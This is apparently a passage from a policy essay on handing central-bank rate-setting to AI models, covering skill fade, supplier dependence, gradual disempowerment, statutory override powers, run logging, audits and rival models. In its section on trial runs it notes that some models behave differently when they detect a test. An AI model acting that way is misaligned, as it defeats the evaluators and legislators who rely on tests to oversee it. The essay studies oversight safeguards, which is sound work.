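Central banks have started using language models on documents closely tied to their decisions. The Bank of England uses one to review meeting minutes, though Bailey, its governor, has "mixed feelings" about AI in communications, according to the trade publication Central Banking's *Artificial intelligence* page. Reviewing minutes after a vote is very different from drafting the decision. A survey of 60 economies, described in the World Bank's *How are governments using AI?*, found that governments often adopt AI informally, and that access to it is growing faster than official guidance. Informal use is harder to track, and a legislature can't judge how much its officials rely on AI if their own managers don't know.

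### Losing the ability to do without it

People can overrule a machine only if they can work without it, and some of the skills they need may fade sooner than others. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off the automation. The pilots could still handle the controls fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was and working out what to do next. Members of a rate-setting committee might similarly still be able to hold meetings and vote long after they had forgotten how to judge whether an inflation shock would last.

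A 2025 study of Polish endoscopists by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues suggests this loss can be quick. Before their clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients. Some months after the AI was introduced, the figure was 22.4 per cent for patients they examined without it. The study wasn't randomised, so changes in workload or in the mix of patients could account for some of the fall.

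Central bank economists still practise macroeconomic analysis themselves. Central Banking's *Central banks complement traditional models with AI* reports that most of the 31 central banks in a 2026 benchmarking exercise still use traditional models for this work, though most economics departments now add machine learning or other AI. In November 2025, AI was not a core part of operations at most central banks, according to NDTV's *World's Central Banks Are Wary Of AI, Struggling To Quit The Dollar* (2025).

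A central bank would lose the ability to set rates without the algorithm mainly through retirement. Suppose it has 100 economists who can prepare a rate decision themselves, 10 per cent of them leave each year, and their replacements learn only to operate the algorithm. After ten years 35 of the original economists remain, and after twenty years 12. The bank could prevent this by paying people to practise a task the algorithm already does, but that expense is easy to cut in a year when nothing has gone wrong.

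### Depending on a supplier

A legislature that wants to stop using a machine also needs another machine or a team to replace it. According to Central Banking, a BIS survey found that OpenAI's models were the most popular among central banks. That survey is probably the one behind Cova's *AI readiness in central banks* (BIS, 2026).

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) surveyed 130 central banks and other financial regulators. Of these, 48 per cent used OpenAI's models, though use alone does not show dependence. The survey also found that 65 per cent had internal tools built on an outside company's foundation model, a large general model that other software can build on, while 24 per cent used no foundation models. Global News reported that the survey ran from October 2025 to January 2026, so the figures may already be too low.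 They also cover every kind of internal work, especially supervising banks and markets.

Dependence on a supplier would matter most if the supplier withdrew access. In June 2026 a US export-control directive covering two advanced models led their provider to suspend access, abruptly cutting off Europe. ECB president Christine Lagarde described the episode in a speech reported in The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*. Access to one model returned weeks later, but the other remained available only to organisations that the US administration had vetted. A central bank that used such a model to summarise documents could tolerate the interruption. If the model set the policy rate, a foreign government would have leverage over the country's monetary policy, and democratic control that was already ceremonial would start to give way to control by that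 government.

Competition between suppliers may reduce the danger. The share of AI uses at the world's 50 largest commercial banks that relied on OpenAI's technology fell from half to a third in a year, according to Computer Weekly's *Banks reduce reliance on OpenAI as strategies mature*. But replacing a rate-setting machine would be much harder than replacing a customer-service tool. The new model might choose 4 per cent where the old one chose 4.5, and the central bank could not quickly find out which was better. Smaller institutions would probably struggle most. *Central banks are confronting the AI dilemma* (2025), from OMFIF, a think tank that works with central banks, found that these banks differ in their capability to use AI rather than their enthusiasm for it. Those with the fewest engineers have the strongest reason to buy a finished product.

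### When investors trust the machine more

Suppose a machine recommends a rate of 4.5 per cent, but the rate-setting committee chooses 4 per cent to protect jobs. Investors who have come to trust the machine may suspect that politicians pressured the committee. If they then expect more inflation, they will demand higher yields on long-term bonds, and the committee's lower rate could end up making mortgages more expensive. If fixed mortgage rates rose from 6 to 6.5 per cent, for example, a household taking out a 30-year, $300,000 mortgage would pay about $98 more a month.

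British politicians experienced something like this in September 2022, when Liz Truss's government announced large tax cuts without the usual forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility, the country's independent fiscal watchdog. Yields on 30-year government bonds rose by more than a percentage point within days. The government reversed most of the cuts, and Truss resigned the following month. The missing forecast was only part of the cause. The borrowing itself alarmed investors, and pension funds were forced to sell bonds, which made the fall in prices much worse.

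A rise in yields can usefully warn voters that a policy will cause inflation. It threatens democratic control when investors react to the fact that the committee overruled the machine and ignore its reasons for doing so. If the machine is opaque, investors might have little choice, because they could see its record but could not compare its reasons with the committee's. The higher yields would then seem to confirm that overruling the machine was a mistake, even if they came entirely from investors' belief that it would be, and the next committee would face a larger c.

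### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a similar loss of control across a whole society. They begin by explaining why governments and markets serve people. Elections and consumer choice are part of the reason, but governments have also needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, and firms have needed workers and customers.

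If AI can do more of this work at lower cost, competition will push firms and governments to use it, and they will need people less. Elections would then have to hold governments to account without the help of strikes, tax revolts or officials who refuse orders. Firms enriched by AI could speed up this process by using their money to shape laws in their favour. All this could happen without any AI system seizing power, and each step can look sensible to the people who take it. Kulveit and colleagues think the resulting loss of human influence could be permanent.

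In monetary policy, for example, mass unemployment now costs a government a great deal in lost income tax, so ministers have a reason to care about it even right after an election. If most revenue came from companies that employed hardly anyone, unemployment of 8 per cent would cost the treasury much less.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to produce more of the culture that shapes what people want. This exposes a weakness in the counterfactual test. Voters might have the legal and practical means to change the rate if they wanted something else, but they might never want it if the same few AI systems explained the economy to all of them. The test is informative only if people can form their wishes fairly independently of AI.

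The argument is theoretical, and Norway is a partial counterexample to one of its central steps. The Norwegian state gets a large share of its revenue from oil and gas, which take few workers to produce, yet Norway is among the most democratic countries in the world. It was a democracy before it found oil, so established institutions can evidently survive when a state depends less on its taxpayers. But Norwegians still run the ministries, courts and central bank, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry about a world in which AI does most of that work too.

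### Are independent central banks a ceremony already?

Critics of independent central banks could say that all of this describes the present. Congress last rewrote the Fed's main goals in 1977. Few legislators can follow the Fed's models, hearings seem to change little, and bond investors already punish politicians who interfere.

New Zealand provides evidence that elections can change a central bank's goals. In 2018, under a Labour-led government, parliament gave the central bank a goal of supporting maximum sustainable employment alongside stable prices. After the 2023 election, a new majority removed the employment goal within weeks. Voters elected people who wanted a different rule, and the rule changed twice in five years. It is much harder to establish whether interest rates were different as a result.

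Democratic control over the ECB is weaker. Even if a large majority of euro area voters wanted an employment goal as important as the inflation one, a single government could block the necessary treaty change. This makes the ECB more like Cedar than Birch, since the treaties state the limit openly. But unlike in Cedar, governments still appoint the members of its Governing Council.

In Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulation, replacing four of the committee's twelve members moved the interest rate far more than rewriting the mandate did. A legislature that dislikes a committee's judgement can find hundreds of qualified economists who would judge differently, which keeps c fairly low. With an opaque machine, the legislature would have no seats to fill, and an order to give jobs more weight might have no clear effect on a model that had learned its own trade-off between jobs and inflation. The critics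 are right that hearings alone don't prove control. A country whose legislature had already stopped using its other powers would lose less by adopting the machine.

### Warning signs

Overruling a machine can become harder for years without any effect on interest rates, so people would have to look for evidence of this elsewhere. Any one sign might have an innocent explanation, but several together would be more worrying.

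- The committee stops disagreeing with the machine. If the two would independently differ at 15 per cent of meetings, they would agree at all 24 meetings in a three-year period only about 2 per cent of the time. The machine may simply have become very good, so it matters whether the members reach its rate by their own route or repeat its draft.

- Reviewers miss planted errors. If staff put a false unemployment figure into a rehearsal and nobody on the committee notices, the members are probably not checking the real figures either.

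- Few employees can prepare a rate decision without the machine, and nobody can remember when they last did so.

- The time between a change in the law and a change in the machine's behaviour gets longer, or engineers report that no setting corresponds to what the legislature asked for.

- Only one company bids when the contract comes up for renewal, or a fault at that company delays a rate decision.

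- Bond yields jump at any hint that officials might depart from the machine's rate, whatever reason they give.

- Publicly reported errors become rarer while the central bank's internal list of corrections grows.

- Candidates for office stop making promises about inflation and jobs because they know they could not keep them, though they may also stop because prices are stable and voters are worried about something else.

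## Safeguards that keep the power to decide in elected hands

To retain real control over interest rates, a legislature has to make some decisions itself, starting with the goal. Human rate-setters can work towards a goal that the law states loosely, but for an algorithm, somebody has to choose numbers that define the goal.

### Putting a price on lost output

Take again the loss function

L = (π − 2)² + λy²,

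where π is inflation, y is the output gap and λ is the weight on lost output. Suppose a machine can either leave inflation at 3 per cent with no lost output, for a loss of 1, or bring it down to 2 per cent with output 1.5 per cent below potential, for a loss of 2.25λ. It brings inflation down if λ is 0.25 and leaves it alone if λ is 1. The choice turns at a λ of about 0.44.

Few legislators have an opinion on whether λ should be 0.3 or 0.6, but they can say how much output they would give up for a year to bring inflation down from 3 per cent to 2. If they would give up at most y per cent, then λ is 1/y². An answer of 2 per cent gives a λ of 0.25, and 1 per cent gives a λ of 1. By a common rule of thumb, unemployment rises by half a point for each 1 per cent of lost output. In a workforce of 30 million, a λ of 0.25 therefore means accepting up to 300,000 more people out of work, and a λ of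 1 up to 150,000.

A party representing savers and a party representing builders could agree on every forecast and still want different values of λ, so the choice of λ should be decided by an election.

Parliaments have so far avoided setting numerical weights for central banks' goals. Australia's original Act of 1959 listed three goals for its central bank without weighting them (Federal Register of Legislation, 1959). The version in force from March 2025 requires the bank's Monetary Policy Board to set policy in the way that, in the Board's opinion, best contributes to price stability and full employment (Federal Register of Legislation, *Reserve Bank Act 1959*, 2025). Britain's *Bank of England Act 1998* ranks the Bank's goals by requiring it to maintain price stability and, "subject to that", support the government's policy on growth and employment.

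People can interpret such wording sensibly, as the Bank of England did after the 2016 referendum when it let inflation overshoot to protect jobs. A machine that applied the British ranking literally would allow a recession of any depth to remove the last tenth of a percentage point of excess inflation. If parliament handed over the decision without choosing λ, the machine's engineers would have to choose it, or its value would be estimated from past data.

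### Cases the formula leaves out

Writing λ into law settles the trade-off between inflation and output, but the formula leaves out everything else. A 1.5 per cent loss of output adds the same amount to L whether everyone works slightly shorter hours or one town loses its shipyard. The formula also treats 1 per cent inflation as being as bad as 3 per cent, which legislators may not have intended.

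Some omissions are more dangerous. Suppose two policies both lead to 2 per cent inflation and output at its potential over the next two years, but under one of them households borrow so much that the country has a one in twenty chance of a banking crisis in year five. If the machine calculates the loss L over only the first two years, L is zero for both policies.

In the spring of 2020, governments deliberately closed shops and restaurants. If statisticians left potential output at its old level, the formula would show a huge slump and produce much lower rates. If they lowered potential output to match the closures, the formula would show almost no slump. Either choice is defensible, but the people who had voted for a λ of 0.5 in an ordinary year would not have voted on it.

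Legislators could add terms for household debt and regional unemployment to the algorithm's goal, but each would need its own weight, and they cannot add a term for a shock that nobody has imagined. A legislature that fixes the goal in advance therefore also needs a way to step in later.

### Override powers in three countries

In Britain, Australia and Canada, the law lets ministers override the central bank on monetary policy, and parliament is told when they do. The table draws on section 19 of the Bank of England Act 1998, section 11 of Australia's Reserve Bank Act as it stood in March 2025, and section 14 of the Bank of Canada Act as published by the Department of Justice Canada.

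| | United Kingdom | Australia | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Treasury, after consulting the Bank's governor | The Governor-General, on ministers' advice, after the Treasurer and the board have failed to agree | The minister, with cabinet approval, after consulting the Bank's governor |
| Condition | The public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" both require it | A difference of opinion over whether a policy is best for Australians | A difference of opinion over monetary policy |
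| What parliament receives | The order | The order and a written statement from each side, within 15 sitting days | The directive, normally within 15 days, after its publication in the official gazette |
| When it ends | After 28 days unless both Houses approve it, and after three months in any case | When the government ends it | At the end of the period stated in the directive |

No Australian government has ever used the power, and no British or Canadian government is known to have used its own.

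The British power is the hardest to invoke but also sweeping. While an order is in force, the Bank's statutory goals do not apply, and the Treasury can change the rules for the Monetary Policy Committee. A 1946 law gave the Treasury a general power to direct the Bank, which covered monetary policy until the 1998 Act excluded it. *Executive Override of Central Banks* (2020), a law article comparing Britain with the United States, still counts four Treasury powers of direction over the Bank, including the one for extreme circumstances.

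In 1961, Canada's government fell out with the central bank's governor, James Coyne, because it thought his policy was too tight. It had no power to direct him, so it tried to pass a law removing him, and he resigned. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, took the job on the understanding that a government could overrule the Bank only by a public, written directive, and that a governor who could not accept the directive should resign. Parliament wrote the power to issue such directives into law in 1967.

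All three procedures depend on both sides being able to argue their case. Australia's board must give the Treasurer a statement about the disagreement, which legislators can compare with the government's. If the board had merely passed on a rate chosen by an opaque algorithm, it might have little to offer beyond an after-the-fact explanation, and Parliament would have no comparable argument to weigh against the Treasurer's.

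### Australia's debate over abolishing its power

In April 2023 an independent review of the Reserve Bank of Australia recommended abolishing the government's power to override the Bank. The reviewers argued that no government had used the power and that a government could undermine the Bank's independence just by threatening to use it. The Nightly's *Greens and Labor seal 11-hour deal to shake up central bank structure* reports that the reviewers also thought keeping the power would damage the Bank's credibility. The Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, accepted the recommendation and put it in a bill.

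The best record of the case against abolishing the power is the Parliament of Australia's *Coalition Senators' Dissenting Report*. The opposition senators who wrote it had other complaints about the bill, so they had reason to choose evidence that suited them. But some of their witnesses were not obvious supporters of political control. Ian Macfarlane, who ran the Reserve Bank from 1996 to 2006, told them that abolition would be a big mistake. He thought the power could resolve the kind of irreconcilable dispute that arises once or twice a century. He added that the power was not irrelevant just because it had never been used, since senior officials had often discussed it.

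The reviewers replied, among other things, that parliament could still pass a law in an emergency, and that it was better for parliament to hold the power than ministers. Macfarlane expected such a law to be hasty. Peter Costello, a former Treasurer, said it might lack the existing restrictions, such as the duty to put both sides' positions before parliament. The dispute was therefore more about whether politicians should agree on the procedure before they need it than about whether they should have the last word. Macfarlane and Costello have the better argument on the procedure, because legislators design safeguards more carefully when they do not know who will be in government during the crisis.

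An older argument concerned democracy. A 1981 inquiry rejected full independence for the Bank as "the substitution of bureaucratic for political discretion". The objection also came from the left. *Senate Economics Legislation Committee submission on Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms)* (Grudnoff, 2024), written on behalf of the Australia Institute, a think tank, called abolition an error.

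The override survived through a political bargain. The opposition withdrew its support for the bill in September 2024, so the government needed the Greens' votes. The Greens first demanded an immediate interest rate cut, then dropped that demand in return for keeping the override and a separate power over bank lending, according to InvestorDaily's *RBA slated for 1 March transformation*. InDaily's *Reserve Bank dual boards finally get green light* (2024) reported that the government had never agreed to force a cut. The *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Act 2024* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) repealed only the opening subsection of section 11 and left the override in place.

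This episode gives some support to both sides. A party whose votes the government needed asked it to put pressure on the central bank for short-term reasons, as the reviewers had feared. The government refused, even though its own bill was at stake. The override power has also not stopped the bank from making unpopular decisions. In November 2026 the Reserve Bank raised its rate for the fifth time that year, to 4.85 per cent, and its governor, Michele Bullock, said of the government that "they do not tell me what to do with interest rates", according to Head Topics' *Albanese Signals Spending Cuts After RBA Raises Rates to 4.85 Per Cent*. But the power could still have influenced decisions through private threats, which would leave no public trace.

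### How difficult an override should be

An override that is too easy to use brings back the problem that independence was supposed to solve. In the time-inconsistency model, b is the value the government places on the jobs that surprise inflation brings. Suppose a machine keeps inflation on target, the public expects it to, and the government can overrule the machine at a political penalty of k. If the government does so and pushes inflation b points above target, it lowers its loss by ½b², before counting k. With b = 3, the gain is 4.5.

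If k, the political embarrassment of an override, is 6, the government leaves the machine alone, and unions and firms can believe in low inflation. If k is 2, they know the government will step in, so they build three extra percentage points of inflation into wages and prices, and the machine's independence achieves nothing. But if k is 30 and the machine makes a serious mistake in a crisis, the government will leave the mistake uncorrected even when correcting it would be worth 20. The law should therefore set k between 4.5 and 20, although nobody can measure political embarrassment this precisely.

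The economist Susanne Lohmann developed this argument more fully in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). In her model, the government never has to use its override because the central banker gives way just enough in extreme conditions to prevent it. A machine would do this only if its designers built the government's limits into it. Otherwise, ministers would have to use the override in every serious crisis, and investors might get used to it.

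Replacing a rate-setting committee with an algorithm may also make its decisions politically easier for a minister to overrule, because an algorithm cannot contradict him on television or resign in protest, as the committee's experts can. But overruling it well may be harder, because a government without its own forecasts does not know what rate to choose instead. That will deter a careful minister, but not one who simply wants a lower rate before an election.

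In Britain, the 28 days within which both Houses must approve an order do not run while Parliament is dissolved for an election, so a government could issue an order just before the dissolution and keep it in force throughout the campaign without a vote. If the order cut rates from 6 per cent to 5, a household with a 30-year, £300,000 variable-rate mortgage would save about £188 a month. The government would have to claim extreme economic circumstances, and bond investors might punish it. Even so, a parliament that adopted a rate-setting machine could sensibly require approval before any such order takes effect during a campaign.

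### Delegation with an expiry date

A legislature could also give the algorithm authority for five years at a time, with the decision returning to a committee unless legislators pass a new law. If only one chamber wanted to keep the algorithm, its authority would then end, rather than continue as it would under a permanent law.

Expiry dates have ended central banks before. In 1791 Congress gave the First Bank of the United States a twenty-year charter, and in 1811 renewal failed by one vote in the House and by the vice-president's tie-breaking vote in the Senate. The Second Bank also had a twenty-year charter, and President Andrew Jackson vetoed its renewal in 1832. The Federal Reserve Act of 1913 gave the regional Reserve Banks twenty-year charters too, but Congress removed the time limit in 1927. If the limit had stayed, Congress would have had to decide whether to renew them in about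 1934, soon after thousands of American banks had failed.

An expiry date can force a real decision, but an institution with powerful supporters may get it removed in good times. Renewal can also become routine. Congress repeatedly extended several surveillance powers that it had created or widened in 2001 and 2004, until three lapsed in March 2020 because politicians could not agree on the terms. Accidentally letting an algorithm's authority to set interest rates lapse would be much more disruptive, so the law would have to name people to take over the next morning, and they would need to be able to do the job.

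Expiry also makes the promise of low inflation less credible, because an investor who lends for thirty years has to guess what several future legislatures will do. Five years include only about forty scheduled rate decisions, far too few to judge an algorithm by its results. Legislators could still use the renewal debate to reconsider λ and to ask about the times when the algorithm's decisions surprised its operators.

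### A compulsory human vote

A law could instead require a majority of named people to vote for a rate before it takes effect. Australia's law already comes close. The country's Monetary Policy Board has nine members and a quorum of five, and it decides by a majority of those present and voting. Each member has "complete discretion" and takes no directions from anyone, including the government. A board that committed in advance to following a machine's output would have trouble reconciling that with the law, though no court is known to have considered the point.

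The Act lets the board adopt a procedure for deciding without a meeting, if a majority agrees and the other members know about the proposal. Under such a procedure, five people could approve an interest rate chosen by an algorithm by email in a minute, and it would count as the board's decision. People tend to defer to machines that are usually right, so a legislature that wants board members to use their own judgement has to require more than a vote.

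Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, points out that under American administrative law, agencies must give the true reasons for their actions and may not make up plausible ones afterwards. Under a similar rule, a committee member who voted for 4.5 per cent because the machine recommended it would have to say so, and could not publish a paragraph about wage growth instead. Legislators could then count how often members gave the machine as their reason. Members might still deceive others or themselves, but a false account would be on the record, where colleagues and later documents could contradict it.

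The law also has to specify what happens if no majority emerges. A deadlocked committee that leaves the rate unchanged can loosen policy without choosing to. If the policy rate stays at 4 per cent while inflation rises from 2 to 3 per cent, the rate after inflation falls from about 2 per cent to 1, and borrowing becomes cheaper.

### Decisions that stay with people

In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue that a "non-delegable core" of government decisions should not be left to machines. These are decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences or need moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. They argue that an accountable person must take part in making these decisions, and that reviewing the output afterwards is not enough.

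Engin and colleagues consider several objections. One is that people wrote the rules the machine follows, so its decisions are really human ones. They answer that rules written in advance don't cover the cases in question. Another is that a second AI system could check the first. They reply that this lengthens the chain of authority, but the chain still doesn't end in a person. The objection they take most seriously is that algorithms can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect and contest. They accept that this may be true, but say that it improves the decision and still leaves no one to answer for it.

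That last reply is persuasive only if having someone answerable for the decision matters more than the improvement. Many people would agree that it does for a prison sentence, but this is less obvious for a quarter-point change in the policy rate. Engin and colleagues do not discuss interest rates, and their criteria are hard to apply to them. A builder who loses his job at 58 because of a rate rise may never work again, so the rise can have irreversible effects. If irreversibility is read that broadly, the criteria would rule out binding delegation even to the Taylor rule, which anyone can read.

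A legislature would do better to list particular decisions. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, offers a way to choose them in his book *Unelected Power* (2018). He would let legislators hand a policy to an independent body only if society has a settled goal that the legislature can state clearly enough to monitor, and politicians cannot credibly commit themselves to it. The policy tools must also work reasonably predictably, and experts outside the body must be able to assess them. The body must not have to make big choices about values or about who gains and who loses. The legislature must be able to oversee the body, whose leaders must care about the public esteem that comes with doing the job well.

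A rate-setting machine might meet Tucker's condition on credible commitment better than a committee, as long as it is hard enough to override. It fails his last condition, which relies on public esteem to motivate policymakers, because esteem cannot motivate a machine. His condition that unelected bodies not make big choices about values is difficult for human central banks too, since van 't Klooster argues that rate decisions always involve contested moral choices. Tucker's answer is that the condition rules out only big choices. If the legislature has fixed both the inflation target and λ, the remaining choices are smaller, though those in cases the formula omits can still be very large.

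Applied to a machine, Tucker's conditions suggest that people should at least keep these decisions:

- The inflation target and λ, which only the legislature should set.

- Purchases of particular assets and loans to particular banks, because whoever makes these decisions picks the beneficiaries.

- Suspending the machine and putting it back in charge.

- Large changes in the rate. A limit of a quarter-point per meeting would not be enough, because over eight meetings the machine could still move the rate by two points. A better limit would stop it from going more than half a point from the last rate that people voted for.

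When Congress delegates power to an agency, it must provide an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's use of it. Caputo suggests similar limits for AI systems, including barring them from some areas altogether. The American requirement is a weak legal test, since the Supreme Court used it to strike down federal laws only in 1935 and has accepted wording as vague as "the public interest". Agency officials can interpret such wording and defend their interpretation, but a machine's designers have to turn it into numbers. A legislature that delegates to a machine should therefore be more specific than American courts require.

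Caputo also recommends public participation, modelled on the American practice of publishing a draft rule and inviting comments. A central bank could publish a proposed formula this way, so that a builders' union and a pensioners' group could both challenge the value of λ before it takes effect. It could not do the same for each interest rate decision, because traders would act on the draft before the comments arrived. Caputo calls his analysis preliminary, and it concerns the use of AI to govern AI, so these applications to interest rates go beyond what he claims.

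### Sweden's pension brake

Sweden shows what legislators may do when an automatic formula is about to hurt many voters. In 2001 its parliament added a brake to the state pension system. Once a year, officials divide the system's assets by the pensions it owes. The assets are the estimated value of future contributions plus a buffer fund invested mostly in shares and bonds. If the ratio falls below 1, the brake adjusts pensions downwards automatically, without a vote.

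In 2008 share prices collapsed, and the buffer fund shrank from 898 billion kronor to 707 billion. The calculation at the end of that year was

(6,477 + 707) / 7,428 ≈ 0.967,

with all amounts in billions of kronor. Weak growth in earnings would already have lowered pensions by about 1.3 per cent in 2010, and the brake would have increased the cut to about 4.5 per cent. An election was due that September.

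In 2009 parliament, with the agreement of the five parties that had designed the pension system, changed the formula to use the buffer fund's average value over three years, which was 821 billion kronor. That raised the ratio to about 0.98 and reduced the cut to 3 per cent, so somebody with a pension of 12,000 kronor a month lost 360 kronor instead of 540. The government also lowered pensioners' taxes. But the change had only postponed part of the cut. The average still included the bad year of 2008 when officials next did the calculation, and pensions fell by another 4.3 per cent in 2011. In 2015 parliament softened the brake again, so that each annual adjustment would correct only a third of any gap.

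Legislators were able to replace a single term and keep the rest of the brake because they could read the formula. They could see which number had caused the cut, try a different one and work out what it would save each pensioner. If an opaque model had produced the 4.5 per cent cut, they would have known its size but not which part of the model to change, and might have had to either accept the cut or switch the model off.

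The episode also supports the worry that overrides are too easy. Politicians loosened the brake the first time it was about to take effect, with an election approaching. Unions and firms would have reason to doubt a rate-setting formula that legislators could edit so easily. But when a formula is readable, people can also check what politicians' edits do to it. Any newspaper could calculate that the new average had made the 2010 cut 1.5 percentage points smaller. Swedish voters who disliked the change, however, could not oppose it by voting for the main opposition party, which had agreed to it too.

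## Safeguards that keep overseers able to judge

Any newspaper could check Sweden's pension ratio because it contained only three numbers. A rate-setting model trained on data may contain billions, so overseers have to rely on records, tests and comparisons with other models. Suppose a central bank's model, called "the system" below, proposes a policy rate before each of a committee's eight meetings a year, and the committee votes on the proposal. Several safeguards could help legislators judge the system and the people who use it.

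### Publishing the goal, the data and the version

The central bank would publish the loss function with its value of λ, the data the system used and the version of the model. It would have to keep the data as they stood on the day of the decision. If statisticians first report pay growth of 5 per cent and later revise it to 4.2, anyone who reruns the system on the revised figure could get a different rate and wrongly accuse the bank of tampering.

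The bank can identify the version without giving traders a copy to exploit by publishing a hash, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing a single fitted number in the model changes the string. If parliament's staff later get access to the file, they can recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody has replaced the model since March. But a matching hash doesn't prove that this file produced the March rate, so somebody also has to repeat the run. Publishing λ also doesn't prove that the trained model behaves as λ implies.

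The law should specify in advance what these disclosures must contain, because officials' own explanations can get harder to follow when things go badly. King's College London's *Central bank shifts tone when reputation is threatened, study finds* describes an analysis of more than 900 speeches by members of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee between 1997 and 2024. Their language became more technical when the economy did worse.

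### Recording every run

The BIS's *Governance of AI adoption in central banks* (2025) lists among the risks of AI that a generative model may give different answers to similar questions. Suppose the policy rate is 4 per cent and the system's proposals vary around 4.25 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. If staff run it 20 times and pass on only the highest result, the committee will see about 4.53 per cent on average. Staff would have turned a quarter-point rise into about a half-point one without changing the model.

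A complete record would expose this. For each run, it would include the time, the model version, the data, the instructions, the output, the name of the person who started it, and any figures that staff changed by hand. If each entry includes a hash of the one before, an altered entry will no longer match the hash stored in the next. The legislature should keep its own copy, because the bank could otherwise rewrite the whole record.

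Staff could still experiment on a private copy and log only the run they like. They might also be more reluctant to test awkward scenarios if they expect a hostile politician to read about them.

### Auditing the system before adoption and after updates

An auditor can test whether the system follows the trade-off set in law. In the earlier example, 3 per cent inflation with no lost output and 2 per cent inflation with output 1.5 per cent below potential are equally bad when λ is about 0.44. If the law sets λ at 0.5, the first outcome is better, so the system should leave the rate alone when the auditor feeds it invented data that pose this choice. If it raises the rate, it is giving lost output less weight than the law requires. But the auditor needs a model of the economy to build such cases, and if that model is wrong, the auditor could fail a system that follows the law.

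After an update, the auditor would run the old and new versions on data from the same past meetings. If the new version sets the same rate at 210 meetings but a rate half a percentage point higher at eight meetings with high unemployment, that difference needs an explanation, even if the new version's forecasts have improved on average.

Britain has some experience of this kind of review. In 2023, after inflation had far exceeded its forecasts, the Bank of England asked the former Fed chair Ben Bernanke to review its forecasting. He reported in April 2024, 18 months after inflation had peaked, that some of the Bank's software was badly out of date and that its main model had significant shortcomings. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, complained in *Bernanke Review exposes Bank of England's failings* that the committee's members thought too much alike, so that "the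 same mistakes keep being made, just in a more sophisticated way". The institute has its own views on what those mistakes were. But *Beyond the numbers* (Kourentzes and Fildes, 2026) describes monetary policy decisions as "hardly algorithmic", and an auditor who tests only the software would miss faults in how the members think.

Congress would have to change the law to order a full audit of the Fed, because since 1978 a statute has barred Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, from reviewing the Fed's deliberations and decisions on monetary policy. The Fed expects commercial banks to open their own models to more scrutiny. Its 2011 guidance asked banks to have each model challenged by informed people who had not built it and who could get it changed. In April 2026 the Fed and two other regulators replaced that guidance with a version tailored to each bank's size and risks,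 according to RegAlert's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance doesn't cover a model that the Fed might use to set rates.

### Trial runs beside the committee

In a trial run, the system proposes a rate before every meeting, and staff keep the proposal sealed until the committee has voted. If members saw it first, automation bias could pull their votes towards it, and the trial would overstate how often the committee and the system agree.

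A trial can reveal crashes, erratic proposals and the kinds of month in which the system and the committee disagree, but it is poor at finding rare faults. If a serious fault appears at 5 per cent of meetings, the chance that a two-year trial of 16 meetings misses it is 0.95¹⁶, or about 44 per cent. The trial would need 59 meetings, or more than seven years, to have a 95 per cent chance of catching the fault. If engineers update the model every year, each version is tested at no more than eight meetings.

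Engineers can supplement a trial with thousands of simulated crises, but some models behave differently when they detect a test. The trial also doesn't show how the system would perform with real authority, because the economy responds to the rate the committee sets, not the system's.

### Rival models

Another body, such as a university or an office of the legislature, could run a second model on the same data. The rival can be a short formula. Hetzel (2026), in *Reforming the Federal Reserve*, describes one that Fed staff have used in simulations:

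i = i₋₁ + 0.5(πᶠ − 2) + 0.5(g − g*).

Here i₋₁ is the previous quarter's policy rate, πᶠ is forecast inflation three quarters ahead, g is forecast output growth, and g* is the growth of potential output. With a rate of 4 per cent, forecast inflation of 3, growth of 2.5 and potential growth of 2, the rule gives 4 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 4.75 per cent. Unlike the Taylor rule, it doesn't require the level of the output gap or the real interest rate at which the economy balances, but it does require g*. If AI has raised potential growth to 3 per cent, the rule gives 4.25 per cent instead.

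A more elaborate rival model could repeat the system's mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that, on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. A rival built from different data and methods would be more useful than a second language model from another company, even if its forecasts were slightly worse.

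A shadow committee of economists has long offered an alternative to the Bank of England's judgment on interest rates. Eight economists attended its April 2026 meeting, according to the minutes in the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Shadow Monetary Policy Committee* (2026). The Bank's own committee doesn't have to respond to them. A central bank could ignore a rival model in the same way, unless the law required it to explain large differences between the model's recommendations and its own decisions.

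### One rate decision with the safeguards in place

Suppose the policy rate is 4 per cent and parliament has set λ at 0.5. The bank's system proposes a rise of 50 basis points, while a rival model run by a university for parliament proposes no rise. Both must also forecast the coming year with and without the rise.

| | Inflation at 4 per cent | Inflation at 4.5 per cent | Output gap at 4 per cent | Output gap at 4.5 per cent |
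|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | 3.2 | 2.6 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Rival | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0 | −1.2 |

With the usual loss function, the loss on the system's forecasts is 1.44 without the rise and 0.68 with it. On the rival's forecasts, it is 0.25 without the rise and 0.76 with it. Each proposal therefore has the lower loss on its own forecasts. The rise is better for any λ below about 1.69 on the system's forecasts, but only for λ below about 0.15 on the rival's. Changing λ from 0.5 to 0.3 or 1 would leave both proposals the same, so the disagreement is about the economy and not about how much unemployment is worth accepting.

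The auditor then reruns both models on altered data. This happens in confidence before the vote, since the results would move markets.

| Data | System's inflation forecast at 4 per cent | System's proposed rate | Rival's inflation forecast at 4 per cent | Rival's proposed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 3.2 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
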